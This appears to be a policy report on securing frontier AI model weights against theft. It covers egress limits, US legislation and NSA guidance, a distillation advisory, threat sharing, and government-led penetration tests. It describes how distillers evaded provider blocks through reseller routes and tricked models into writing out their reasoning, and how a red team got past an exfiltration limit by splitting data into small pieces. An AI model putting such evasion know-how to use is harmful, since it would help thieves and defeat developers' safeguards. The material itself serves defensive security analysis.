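All of these experiments involve either servers that answer users or small models on a laboratory's own machines. Network limits don't stop a thief who leaves with a drive, and they do little to protect algorithmic insights. An intruder can also leave the weights where they are and use the hacked servers to run the model without safeguards. Redwood Research considered this less harmful than stealing the weights, because the model's developer can end it once it finds out.

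Training clusters don't send answers to the public, so the re-running check has nothing to compare. If a cluster spans several buildings, huge amounts of data also travel between them, and an intruder might hide a copy of the weights in that traffic. *CloakLM* leaves training to future work because it considers weights that keep changing a different problem.

In one way, a training cluster should be easier to protect than a cluster that serves users, because very little data has to leave it. Researchers need charts, logs and test results, which are much smaller than a checkpoint. Redwood Research therefore suggested training a model in a separate data center with much stricter limits than the one that serves users, then physically carrying the finished weights across. Guards would have to protect that trip, but it happens only once per model, while a network connection is always open. None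 of the experiments measured how much data normally leaves a training cluster, which a company would need to know before capping outgoing data.

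## The NSA's legal duty to write guidance against AI theft

Developers choosing among these defenses have relied largely on outside organizations such as RAND, although the NSA may know more about how foreign intelligence services work. In June 2025, two Republicans and two Democrats in the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would require the agency to use that knowledge to help AI developers.

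### The AI Security Playbook

The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (H.R. 3919, 2025) would have required the NSA's director to write an "AI Security Playbook" through the agency's AI center, now the SISC. The playbook was to be a national plan for protecting the most dangerous AI from states and other well-resourced attackers. The director would have decided which AI qualified. The bill's examples were systems that match or exceed human experts in areas such as biological weapons, hacking, persuasion and self-improvement.

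The NSA would have started by looking for weaknesses in advanced data centers and at developers, especially ones that ordinary computer systems don't share. It would also have identified which models, components and insights would help a rival most. That depends on what the rival already knows, which the NSA is unusually well placed to find out. A training method that Chinese developers worked out a year ago needs little protection from them, but an American company can't easily tell which methods they already have. The playbook also had to include strategies to detect, prevent and respond to cyber threats.

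The last two parts concerned the government's own role. The NSA had to identify the levels of security, "if any", that would require substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI. It also had to analyze what form that involvement would take, including a hypothetical project to build such AI "in a highly secure governmental environment". The description had to cover protection of the weights, security clearances, access controls, counterintelligence and emergency plans. The bill didn't authorize anyone to start this project, and it stated that the part about security levels authorized no regulation or enforcement. Still, Congress would have received an official answer on how much of the security work a private company can do, which RAND and Gladstone could only address from outside government.

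To write the playbook, the NSA would have reviewed companies' security documents, interviewed experts, held round tables and visited sites where developers build AI. The bill gave it no power to enter a site without the owner's consent. The agency would also have had to work with a federally funded research center that had already studied how to protect models from states, a description that fits RAND. The bill exempted all these discussions from the law that opens many federal advisory committees to the public.

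Detailed methods and intelligence assessments could go in a classified annex, but the playbook needed an unclassified part with general advice for companies. The director had to send the two congressional intelligence committees a progress report within 90 days of the bill becoming law and a final report, with a public version, within 270 days.

### From playbook to guidance

In November 2025 Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly proposed a Senate counterpart, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*. It replaced the playbook with "guidance" and left out both parts about the government's role. It was otherwise more practical than the House bill, because it covered sabotage as well as theft, included the whole AI supply chain, and listed measures the guidance had to address, such as protecting model weights, vetting staff and controlling network access. The NSA would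 also have prepared classified material for briefing service providers, and would have had to consult other agencies, including NIST's AI center and the Commerce Department bureau that handles export controls.

Congress then put a much shorter version into Section 6601 of the annual defense authorization act, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025. AGORA's database of AI laws reproduces the section as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025). Much of its wording matches the Senate bill, but it omits most of the obligations the bill would have given the NSA.

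| | House bill | Senate bill | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | States and others with large resources | Same | States only |
| Sabotage | Not covered | Covered | Covered in part |
| Levels of security that need the government | Required | Dropped | Dropped |
| Hypothetical government-run project | Required | Dropped | Dropped |
| Work with companies | Required, with site visits | Required, with site visits | Optional |
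| Version for the public | Required | Required | Optional |
| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 and 365 days | None |
| Computing resources for partners | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Allowed |

The NSA's director must still identify vulnerabilities in advanced AI, focusing on problems unique to protecting it from theft or sabotage by hostile states. The director must also identify the parts of the supply chain and development process that would help a hostile state if it gained access to them, and set out strategies for dealing with cyber threats from such states. The director "shall publish" the guidance, but may choose who receives it and whether to classify it.

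Section 6601 amends an earlier law, described in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*, that gave the center its original tasks. These included writing guidance against "counter-artificial intelligence" (techniques for extracting information from an AI system or manipulating it) and promoting secure use of AI among defense contractors and the managers of national security systems. The center could also take on any other task the director considered appropriate, so the NSA could already have written advice on model theft, but Section 6601 requires it to do so.

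The duty is narrow. The required strategies concern "cyber threats", and the section doesn't mention model weights, insiders or staff vetting. It also doesn't define theft, which both earlier bills defined to include insider threats and side-channel attacks. The NSA can still cover these subjects, but it could probably satisfy the wording with a document about network security, which would have done little to stop an insider like Ding.

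A new and potentially useful provision lets the director work with other agencies, researchers and companies on the safety and security of AI models, and give these partners computing power. Some of the open questions about theft take a lot of computing power to test. Brown and colleagues, for example, didn't have enough to check whether their most heavily compressed model still worked. An agency with large computers could help them finish that experiment, or test defenses on a small cluster before a company builds a big one. But Section 6601 provides no money for this, so the NSA would have to pay for the machines from its existing budget unless the classified part of the budget covers them.

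### No public sign of the guidance

Almost a year after Trump signed the law, there is no public sign of the guidance. The NSA defines the SISC's field as protecting AI systems from "digital attacks, thefts, and damage", but the center's page lists no guidance on theft by foreign states. In 2026 the agency published advice on other subjects, including AI agents (NSA, 2026) and a protocol that connects models to outside tools (Jamison, 2026, *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments*). The closest match is a September advisory on distillation, which deals with copying a model through its answers (ExecutiveGov, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*).

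The guidance may be unfinished, or it may exist in classified form, which the law allows. In that case, the NSA could have given it to other agencies and to company staff with clearances without telling anyone else. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615* (2026) is weak evidence that companies haven't received much guidance. In August the committee wrote that it had "repeatedly heard" of a gap in engaging leading AI firms on counterintelligence risks, and it assigned the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, not the NSA, to draw up a strategy.

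The law sets no deadline for the NSA, so the agency isn't late. The House timetable, which Congress dropped, would have required a final report with a public version by September 14, 2026. The Senate timetable would have required a progress report in June and the final report by December 18. The Senate and House Intelligence Committees' *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* set deadlines for about ten other tasks but none for this one, although the committees may have added one in classified instructions.

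Agencies sometimes ignore even a clear legal duty. In the same statement, the committees complain that intelligence and defense officials never set up the working group on lessons from Ukraine that the previous year's law required, and that the intelligence agencies didn't respond to repeated questions about it. The law doesn't require the NSA to report its progress on the AI guidance, so Congress will have to ask whether the agency has finished it.

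The NSA is also reorganizing. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, reported a plan for five mission centers, with work expected to start in October. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* reported that full operation was expected in January 2027. A new AI center could eventually give the guidance more staff, but a reorganization can easily delay a document with no due date. The director may also close the SISC from late December 2027, but must give Congress a written explanation six months in advance.

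### What the 2027 intelligence bill would add

The Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), S. 4615, would give the center more work but set no date for the missing guidance. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026. The bill would create a three-year trial in which the center shares intelligence with AI companies that work for the intelligence agencies or the military. It would bar the use of any channel the NSA sets up for the trial to establish standards or best practices, so the trial couldn't replace the guidance.

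Another section would have the center offer researchers a subsidized test-bed, a secure computing environment where they could examine companies' models before release, with the companies' consent. The NSA would then have to share advice based on those tests, which the companies could choose whether to follow. The tests would help find flaws in a model but would reveal less about the locks, networks and employees around it.

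The section has two mistakes that need to be fixed before it becomes law, which congressional lawyers can easily do. It directs the NSA to use computing resources provided under a Biden executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Its numbering also conflicts with Section 6601, so if Congress passed it unchanged, the rules for the anti-theft guidance would refer to the paragraph about the test-bed.

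The House has its own *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), H.R. 9624. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) says it would "codify and expand" the center's role, although the center has been in law since 2024.

The Senate bill's toughest provisions on theft concern criminal prosecution, which comes only after the theft. According to the committee's report, they would count any enterprise based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea as a foreign instrumentality in economic espionage cases. Under that rule, prosecutors could probably have argued that Ding meant to benefit his own company in Shanghai, without having to connect him to the Chinese government.

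### What guidance could change

NSA guidance would be most valuable where the least is publicly known, such as whether shielded rooms are worth the money or whether states can steal weights through side channels. The NSA may know which attacks work, either from its own operations or from watching other countries'. Even a short list of methods that foreign intelligence services have used against technology companies would help security teams spend their budgets better.

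Guidance can also help a security officer persuade colleagues, because executives can dismiss an employee's worry about a cheap server component more easily than a warning from the NSA. Insurers and large customers could ask whether a developer follows the guidance, and a developer that ignored it would find a later theft harder to explain.

Detailed advice already exists outside the government. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 security controls and estimates that a company could introduce them in six to 12 months. RAND adapted the controls from a NIST catalog that many federal contractors already use. The NSA could build on this list rather than write another, by marking the controls that matter most against particular states and adding what RAND left out because its researchers had no access to the relevant intelligence.

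Guidance is much weaker when the recommended measure is expensive. Suppose a more secure site costs an extra $500 million and reduces the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $1 billion in lost business, the site saves it an average of $200 million, so building it loses money. If the same theft would also cost the country $10 billion, the site is well worth building. These figures are made up, but there is a real gap between private and public losses, and it widens when a company fears that a competitor will spend the money on research instead. Guidance can explain this problem to executives, but it doesn't give them a reason to pay for the more secure site.

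Section 6601 also gives the NSA no reliable way to check whether companies follow its advice, because it doesn't authorize inspections or require companies to report which measures they have adopted. Some companies may volunteer this information, but they are likely to be the ones with the least to hide. The law also gives the government no power over foreign suppliers.

Classified guidance can include more about real attacks, but many of the engineers who would have to act on it lack clearances. The House bill dealt with this sensibly by combining public advice with a classified annex.

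Companies may also wonder what the NSA's guidance leaves out, because a flaw that endangers an American cluster may help the agency break into a Chinese one. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose such flaws or keep them for its own use. The Senate bill would have the NSA's director evaluate how well this process identifies flaws in AI. That is a reasonable request, though the NSA has a stake in the process its director would be evaluating.

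### The case for keeping it voluntary

There are good reasons not to turn the NSA's advice into rules. A company will speak more openly about its weaknesses to an adviser than to an agency that can punish it. The NSA has little experience as a regulator. Americans who remember the Snowden documents may not want an intelligence service inspecting private companies, and foreign customers might object too.

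Rules could also lock in the wrong defenses, because they are harder to correct than guidance. A rule written in 2024 might have relied too heavily on confidential computing, which researchers defeated the next year. A small developer whose models no foreign state wants would also gain little from expensive rules.

Voluntary guidance can later become binding. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that federal contracts already require companies to follow some NIST publications that began as guidance. Congress also used purchasing rules elsewhere in the same defense act. Section 1513 orders the development of physical and cybersecurity requirements for AI that the Defense Department buys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Developers can refuse those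 requirements only by giving up the sale.

RAND has outlined stronger arrangements, including government-enforced standards for high-risk developers, a program that approves developers for federal work, and an industry body that certifies its members. The mildest model it described is self-regulation backed by government standards, intelligence and technical help. Section 6601 is closest to that model but makes most of the help optional.

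The argument for making the first edition of the guidance voluntary is persuasive, since nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. But it doesn't justify most of what Congress removed, because the House bill was already voluntary for companies. Its requirements to meet deadlines, release a public version and write reports applied only to the NSA, so Congress could restore them all without regulating developers.

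## How US agencies share threat information with AI developers

In June 2026, when the NSA still had not published its guidance on AI theft, President Trump signed two documents instructing agencies to work directly with AI companies. In September, three agencies published an advisory on Chinese companies that copy American models. The advisory is the best public example so far of how shared intelligence can help a developer.

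The NSA founded its AI security center after a study identified theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, according to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). The center is part of the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the Collaboration Center had more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies as partners and was forming a smaller number of partnerships with AI companies.

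### What the June memorandum orders

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, is mostly about speeding up the use of AI in military and intelligence work. It addresses theft from AI developers mainly in one paragraph, which orders four officials to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. The officials are the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defense secretary), the secretary of energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director, who must act through the agency's AI center.

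These partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, running joint red-team exercises, helping vet staff, doing security research that companies can't do alone, and improving physical and cyber security at data centers. Agencies may also give developers the kind of technical support that defense contractors get. The NSA already offers those contractors free services, such as a filter that blocks connections to known malicious websites.

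The list is broader than Section 6601, which requires strategies only for cyber threats, because it also covers people and buildings. But the officials only have to build partnerships, and everything on the list is optional, so an agency could arguably comply through occasional contact. The FBI isn't one of the four, which is odd because it would investigate a suspicious recruiter. Its director received the memorandum and the FBI can still take part, but the paragraph doesn't require anyone to include it.

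The memorandum sets several deadlines that bear on theft:

| Task | Officials responsible | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap for secure computing | The president's science adviser and budget director | September 3 |
| Classified annex | Not named | September 3 |
| Partnerships with developers | The four officials above | October 3 |
| Basic AI security practices for national security agencies | Secretary of war, director of national intelligence, NSA director | October 3 |

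The roadmap has to ensure that national security agencies get enough computing power. It should include new AI computing facilities with high security requirements and a range for testing AI, if Congress pays for them. These would belong to the government, so they wouldn't directly protect a private cluster.

Under another paragraph, the director of national intelligence is to prioritize collecting and analyzing foreign AI technology. The results could show American developers which of their methods rivals already have.

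All these deadlines have passed. The memorandum doesn't require anyone to announce the partnerships or publish the roadmap, so outsiders can't tell how much the agencies have done.

### A clearinghouse for software flaws

Three days earlier, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI models now find flaws faster than software makers can fix them, and several companies may report the same flaw. The clearinghouse checks the reports, removes duplicates and decides which flaws need fixing first.

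The government launched Gold Eagle on July 14, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), and the White House (2026) said the program was already receiving reports. It discloses flaws through a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University. Companies still have to report break-ins through other channels, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

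Operators of training clusters should benefit from Gold Eagle, for example when someone reports a flaw in a widely used management controller. But it only handles security flaws, so developers won't learn from it which foreign service is planning to use a flaw, or that a new engineer is secretly working for a foreign state.

In the same order, the government invites developers to give it access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, and the order rules out mandatory licensing, as Defense One (2026) reported. Early access creates a security risk because anyone who can reach an unreleased model could leak it. The order therefore requires protections against hackers and insiders.

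### The advisory on distillation

In April 2026 the White House promised to share intelligence with American companies, according to New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026). It also accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). American companies had been complaining about distillation for months. On February 12, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had used disguised routes to harvest ChatGPT's answers. The same day, Google reported campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. Later that month, Anthropic accused Chinese labs of using 24,000 fake accounts.

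On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of making millions of requests since at least late 2024 to extract billions of tokens from models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies concluded that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy.

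According to the advisory, the Chinese companies reached the models through "transfer stations", a gray market of resellers that hide where requests come from. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among many developers, and automatically switched routes when a provider blocked one. Some of their prompts tricked a model into writing out its reasoning, which is valuable because a copy trained on it learns how to solve a problem as well as the answer. MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

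The first of the three steps the agencies recommend is for developers to look for suspicious use. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the main signs, which include accounts that are active around the clock, new subscriptions that reach their limit immediately, groups of accounts that behave alike, and sudden changes in identifying details. Each sign can have an innocent explanation. For example, a business that runs automated reports overnight also uses a model around the clock. The signs are therefore stronger evidence when several appear together.

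The developer can next make the answers less useful to a suspected copier by shortening the model's reasoning, varying its style, or secretly moving the account to a weaker model. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that an ordinary customer suspected by mistake gets worse answers and has no way of knowing. This criticism is fair, especially of the secret switch. Asking suspected copiers for proof of identity first would avoid some of these mistakes, and the agencies recommend stronger identity checks.

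Finally, developers, cloud companies and resellers should compare what they see.

### What one company could not have learned alone

A developer sees only its own traffic, and someone copying its model can make that traffic look harmless by using many accounts. Ten million questions spread over 24,000 accounts is only about 400 per account. The pattern may become obvious only when several companies compare internet addresses, payment details and timing. Outsiders sometimes notice the copying first. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface, according to Just Security.

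The agencies also reported that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model, and that StepFun organized its access around pools of employee accounts. An American developer might suspect that a foreign model was trained on its data if the model's output resembled that of its own, but it would struggle to prove this. It also could not easily find out what the Chinese government knew. The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than that the government ordered them. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

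The agencies don't explain how they know this, and some of it may have come from the American companies. Some details also look wrong. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, and DeepSeek had released V3 and R1 by January 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of V3 and R1, but their dates for the campaign would still be too early. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download.

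The central accusation doesn't depend on these details. Toner, a researcher and former OpenAI board member, had told the Senate in April that the evidence of Chinese distillation was strong (Toner, 2026). But the mistakes show why companies want to see the evidence behind a warning before they act on it.

Sharing may also achieve less than the agencies hope. In the Lawfare newsletter *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the April plan would worry Chinese labs and argued that Washington has too little leverage over China's AI industry. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that the American companies face lawsuits for allegedly training on copyrighted work. This makes their complaint less sympathetic, but the warning is just as useful.

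### Why this does not protect weights

Watching customer accounts or altering a model's answers would not stop someone from copying a checkpoint, because the thief doesn't need an account. A warning that helped to protect weights might instead identify a flaw in server firmware that foreign hackers are using, a front company that recruits engineers, or a shipment that someone has tampered with. Agencies learn such things largely by spying, so this information is harder to share than evidence of distillation, much of which is in the companies' own logs.

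### How a secret becomes a warning

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which foreign hackers discuss a flaw in the management controllers at an American data center. The agency can warn the company in two ways without exposing its source.

One way agencies share threat information is through a classified briefing. An official meets the company's security chief, who has a clearance, in a room where phones are forbidden. The chief hears the full details of the threat but can't repeat them to engineers who lack clearances, and who may reasonably ask why they should take 1,000 servers offline in the middle of a training run.

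Agencies can also share a declassified version, which intelligence officers call a tearline because it was once printed below a line where the reader could tear the page. It might say only "update these controllers by Friday and look for connections to these addresses". Engineers can act on that immediately, but they can't judge how serious the threat is. Even the addresses can give the source away. If the hackers have set up a server but not yet used it, a company that blocks it reveals that somebody has been watching them.

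The sender also marks who may see the warning, usually with the Traffic Light Protocol. Red warnings are only for the people who receive them. Amber warnings may be shared within the recipient's organization and sometimes with its clients, green ones with the wider security community, and clear ones with anybody. The agencies marked the distillation advisory clear, so the six accused companies can read it and learn which practices to change. A restricted version could have given American developers more detail, and the agencies may have sent them one without outsiders knowing.

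Declassifying a warning also takes time. Nearly seven months passed between OpenAI's complaint to the House committee and the advisory. That delay is tolerable for a campaign that lasts years, but hackers trying to steal a checkpoint can change their network addresses within hours.

### Liability, leaks and antitrust law

Companies also have to share information with the government, and their lawyers often resist this. Reporting a break-in could give customers or shareholders grounds to sue, and the report could leak to the press or reach a regulator. Developers that share threat information with competitors also risk being accused of collusion, particularly if they all then refuse to serve the same customer.

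The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses many of these fears. It protects companies from liability, antitrust claims, and regulatory enforcement when they share information about cyber threats and defenses, and it protects the confidentiality of what they share, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. The law expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends it again. The House has passed an extension to 2035 as part of the annual defense bill, and 35 business associations want Congress to keep it, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the Senate, homeland security committee chair Rand Paul has insisted that any long-term renewal include a provision about speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Companies could still share information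 if the law lapsed, but their lawyers would probably want to approve each exchange.

It is also unclear how well the law covers distillation. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes acts that only violate consumer terms of service, and a distiller may be a paying customer who does little more than that. Using fake identities or evading safeguards probably goes beyond a terms-of-service violation, but a cautious lawyer could still hesitate. SecureWorld notes that the advisory doesn't specify who should organize the sharing or what legal protection companies would have.

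Many industries partly solve this problem with an information sharing and analysis center, which collects warnings from its members and passes them on. According to a Fudan University analysis, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for such a center for AI, and American AI companies have begun to cooperate against distillation in what Bloomberg called a "rare collaboration". A permanent center could remove prices and customers' names from warnings before passing them on, which would address much of the antitrust concern.

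### How Britain advises technology firms

In Britain, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of the domestic security service MI5, advises companies on protecting people and buildings. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, advises them on protecting computers and networks. Together they publish *Secure Innovation*, free guidance for young technology companies that treats hostile states as a normal business risk. It advises companies to make a board member responsible for security and to identify their most important assets. It also covers investors, suppliers, foreign travel and new staff.

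The advice is fairly basic, but a founder can read it in an afternoon without a security clearance, and it covers both bribed employees and hacked servers. The United States and its intelligence allies have since published their own versions. The NCSC also led work on guidelines for developing AI systems securely, which CISA, the NSA and the FBI co-signed in 2023. They cover protecting model weights in general terms.

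Another useful British scheme is Industry 100, in which employees of private companies work part-time inside the NCSC. A similar scheme at the NSA could let an engineer who knows how checkpoints move around a cluster work with analysts familiar with what foreign hackers are looking for. The engineer could tell the analysts which parts of a secret report a developer needs, so that they could declassify only those parts.

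*Secure Innovation* is mainly for small firms, and following it would not bring a leading developer anywhere near SL5. Britain also has few companies that train the most capable models, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The British approach is therefore a good example for the public part of American guidance, but it doesn't replace classified warnings.

### Objections to the NSA's role

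Secrecy makes it hard to hold these partnerships to account. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, the civil liberties group EPIC complains that NSPM-11 gives agencies little detail on how to respect constitutional rights and replaces a Biden memorandum that stressed them. Help with vetting staff is a particular worry, because if an intelligence agency secretly tells a developer not to trust an engineer, the engineer may lose their job without learning why or getting a chance to respond.

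Agencies can't publish their sources, but they could publish how many companies they help and how many warnings they send. Congress's intelligence committees can examine the rest. If a company vetting its staff receives a secret warning about someone, it could limit that person's access while it investigates, without ever treating the warning alone as enough to dismiss them.

Another objection is that the NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Chinese investigators had published what they described as evidence of an NSA hacking operation in China. Keeping software flaws secret for such operations can backfire. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and lost control of the tool that exploited it. In 2017 criminals and foreign states used the stolen tool in attacks such as WannaCry, which disrupted British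 hospitals.

A developer that shows the NSA its defenses has to trust the agency not to use the knowledge itself or let it leak. But the NSA's experience attacking networks makes its advice valuable, and it has a strong interest in keeping American models safe, since the national security agencies run on AI infrastructure they don't own, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. A company can reduce the risk by asking for warnings without handing over its network plans, or by working through CISA, which has no foreign spying mission, though it would lose some detail.

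The government's dispute with Anthropic could make developers less willing to discuss their security with agencies. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Defense Department clashed over how the military could use the company's models. The department then labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. NSPM-11, issued three months later, directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. A developer in such a dispute may not want to show the same department where its security is weak. Other developers may wonder whether the government will help with their security only if they agree with it on other issues.

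The memorandum partly addresses this by letting an agency keep a contract it would otherwise have to end, for up to a year at a time, for certain reasons, including threat intelligence sharing. The head of the agency must report each exception to the White House, which might discourage some from asking for one. But an agency doesn't need a contract to warn a company. The September advisory describes attacks on Claude in detail, so the dispute evidently hadn't stopped the agencies from collecting or publishing information about threats to Anthropic's models.

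Congress could give developers a firmer guarantee of warning by requiring US intelligence agencies to tell them about planned thefts of model weights. The agencies already have a similar duty, with some exceptions, to warn people when they learn of plans to kill or kidnap them. The new duty would still need exceptions to protect sources, but whether a company got a warning would no longer depend on its relationship with the Pentagon.

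## Government-led penetration tests and what they offer AI clusters

A warning about foreign hackers only helps a developer that is able to act on it. The most direct way to check a developer's defenses is a penetration test, an authorized attempt to break in. NSPM-11 lets US agencies hold joint red-team exercises with AI companies but doesn't explain how to run them. Two older programs show how such tests can be run. British financial regulators have overseen simulated attacks on banks since 2014, and CISA sends its own red teams against federal agencies and infrastructure operators that ask for a test.

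### How the Bank of England tests a bank

The British program, CBEST, covers banks, insurers and other institutions that the financial system depends on. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, regulators can ask for a test as part of routine supervision or after an incident, and a firm can also volunteer.

The firm being tested hires two independent, accredited companies, one to study its likely attackers and the other to imitate them. The regulators do none of the hacking. A small control group of senior staff manages the test and must keep it secret from everyone else at the firm, because guards and analysts who expect an attack behave differently.

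Scoping and hiring take about six weeks, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide*. The regulator chooses the services that matter most, and the firm lists the systems behind each one. They then agree on what the testers should try to do, such as read secret data, alter it or make a service unavailable.

The intelligence company then spends about ten weeks on two reports. One describes what an outsider could find out about the firm, including leaked documents and exposed servers. The other describes the groups most likely to attack it and the methods they have used elsewhere. The two companies use these reports to write scenarios, each with a particular attacker and goal. In an ordinary penetration test, the testers may instead look for any flaw they can find. The firm also gives the intelligence company some inside information, since a real attacker could spend months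 collecting it and wouldn't have to obey the law.

The test takes about 14 weeks, including planning, and uses the firm's live systems. The testers usually report progress every week. If they get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg up", such as access to the next system, so that they have time to test the inner defenses. The control group can halt the test if it might damage something. CREST, the industry body that certifies the testers, also stresses this rule.

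The assessment takes nine to 12 months on average and has no pass mark. The firm writes a repair plan, the regulator comments on it, and supervisors then follow the repairs for six to 12 months or longer. The testers have to tell the regulator if the firm leaves weak systems out of the test, warns its security staff about it, or presses for a more favorable report.

### What the latest round found

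The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers the latest published round of tests, which consisted of 13 assessments from 2025. Testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment, and most often imitated highly capable states, organized criminals and malicious insiders.

Most of the weaknesses were basic. Firms had not installed software updates, had allowed weak passwords, or had given accounts more access than they needed. Some employees kept passwords in spreadsheets, and some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling. Poorly adjusted monitoring systems missed early signs of an attack or failed to detect data leaving the network.

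The firms had nevertheless rated their own handling of threat intelligence above target in every area. This is a reason not to rely on self-assessment, although the ratings may still be accurate, because a firm can understand its enemies well and still have bad passwords. British regulators have run these tests for more than a decade and still find such problems, so an AI developer should expect its first test to find many.

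### The European version

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, makes similar tests compulsory for financial firms that the authorities select, normally at least once every three years. The attack must last at least 12 weeks, and the testers and defenders then review it together. Firms that share a technology supplier can arrange a pooled test of that supplier, which would suit AI developers that rent computing from the same cloud company.

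TIBER-EU is the European Central Bank's framework for these tests. *Testing phase threat intelligence scenarios* explains that testers can start from a general report on who attacks each type of institution and how, then tailor it to one firm. US agencies, including the NSA, could write a similar general report for all AI developers.

### A three-month attack on an infrastructure operator

CISA runs penetration tests with its own staff and contractors as the attackers, and publishes some of the results without naming the target. Its *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a test of about three months that an American infrastructure operator had requested.

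The team started with no inside knowledge. It sent fake emails to 13 employees, and one employee opened two malicious files, but a security tool blocked both. The tool also raised an alert, which nobody read. The team then found a web shell (a hidden program that lets someone control a server through a web page) that an earlier security test had left behind. The server also ran outdated software. The operator's security staff had warned management about that software, but management had accepted the risk.

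The team used this server to reach a shared drive with the files of hundreds of users, including 61 private login keys. Within a week it had set up hidden ways back into four other servers. About two weeks after breaking in, it took over a domain controller, the machine that manages accounts and logins, and could then get into nearly any Windows computer in the organization. It eventually opened a screen used to monitor the operator's equipment but never found a path to the separate network where the equipment was connected.

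The defenders began hunting for the intruders only after CISA officially told them about the flaw. They did fairly well on their Linux machines, where they noticed someone using a powerful key at odd hours and cut the intruders back to four computers. They missed most of the activity on their Windows machines. CISA and the few insiders who knew about the test eventually asked the defenders to watch without interfering so that the test could continue.

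In the second part of the test, the team deliberately made its activity easy to detect to see who would react. It tried to send out a gigabyte of fake sensitive data, but a proxy, a server that handles outgoing traffic, probably blocked the transfer. The team then sent the same data in 100-megabyte pieces, which worked. The operator blocked the destination hours later. The success of the smaller transfers is the most useful result in the advisory for an AI developer, because an egress limit that checks only the size of each transfer would fail in the same way, so the limit has to count the total data sent.

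CISA concluded that the operator relied too much on security software installed on individual computers and didn't watch its network closely enough. It also said that staff needed more training and resources, and that leaders had underestimated a danger their own experts had reported.

### Alerts that nobody followed up

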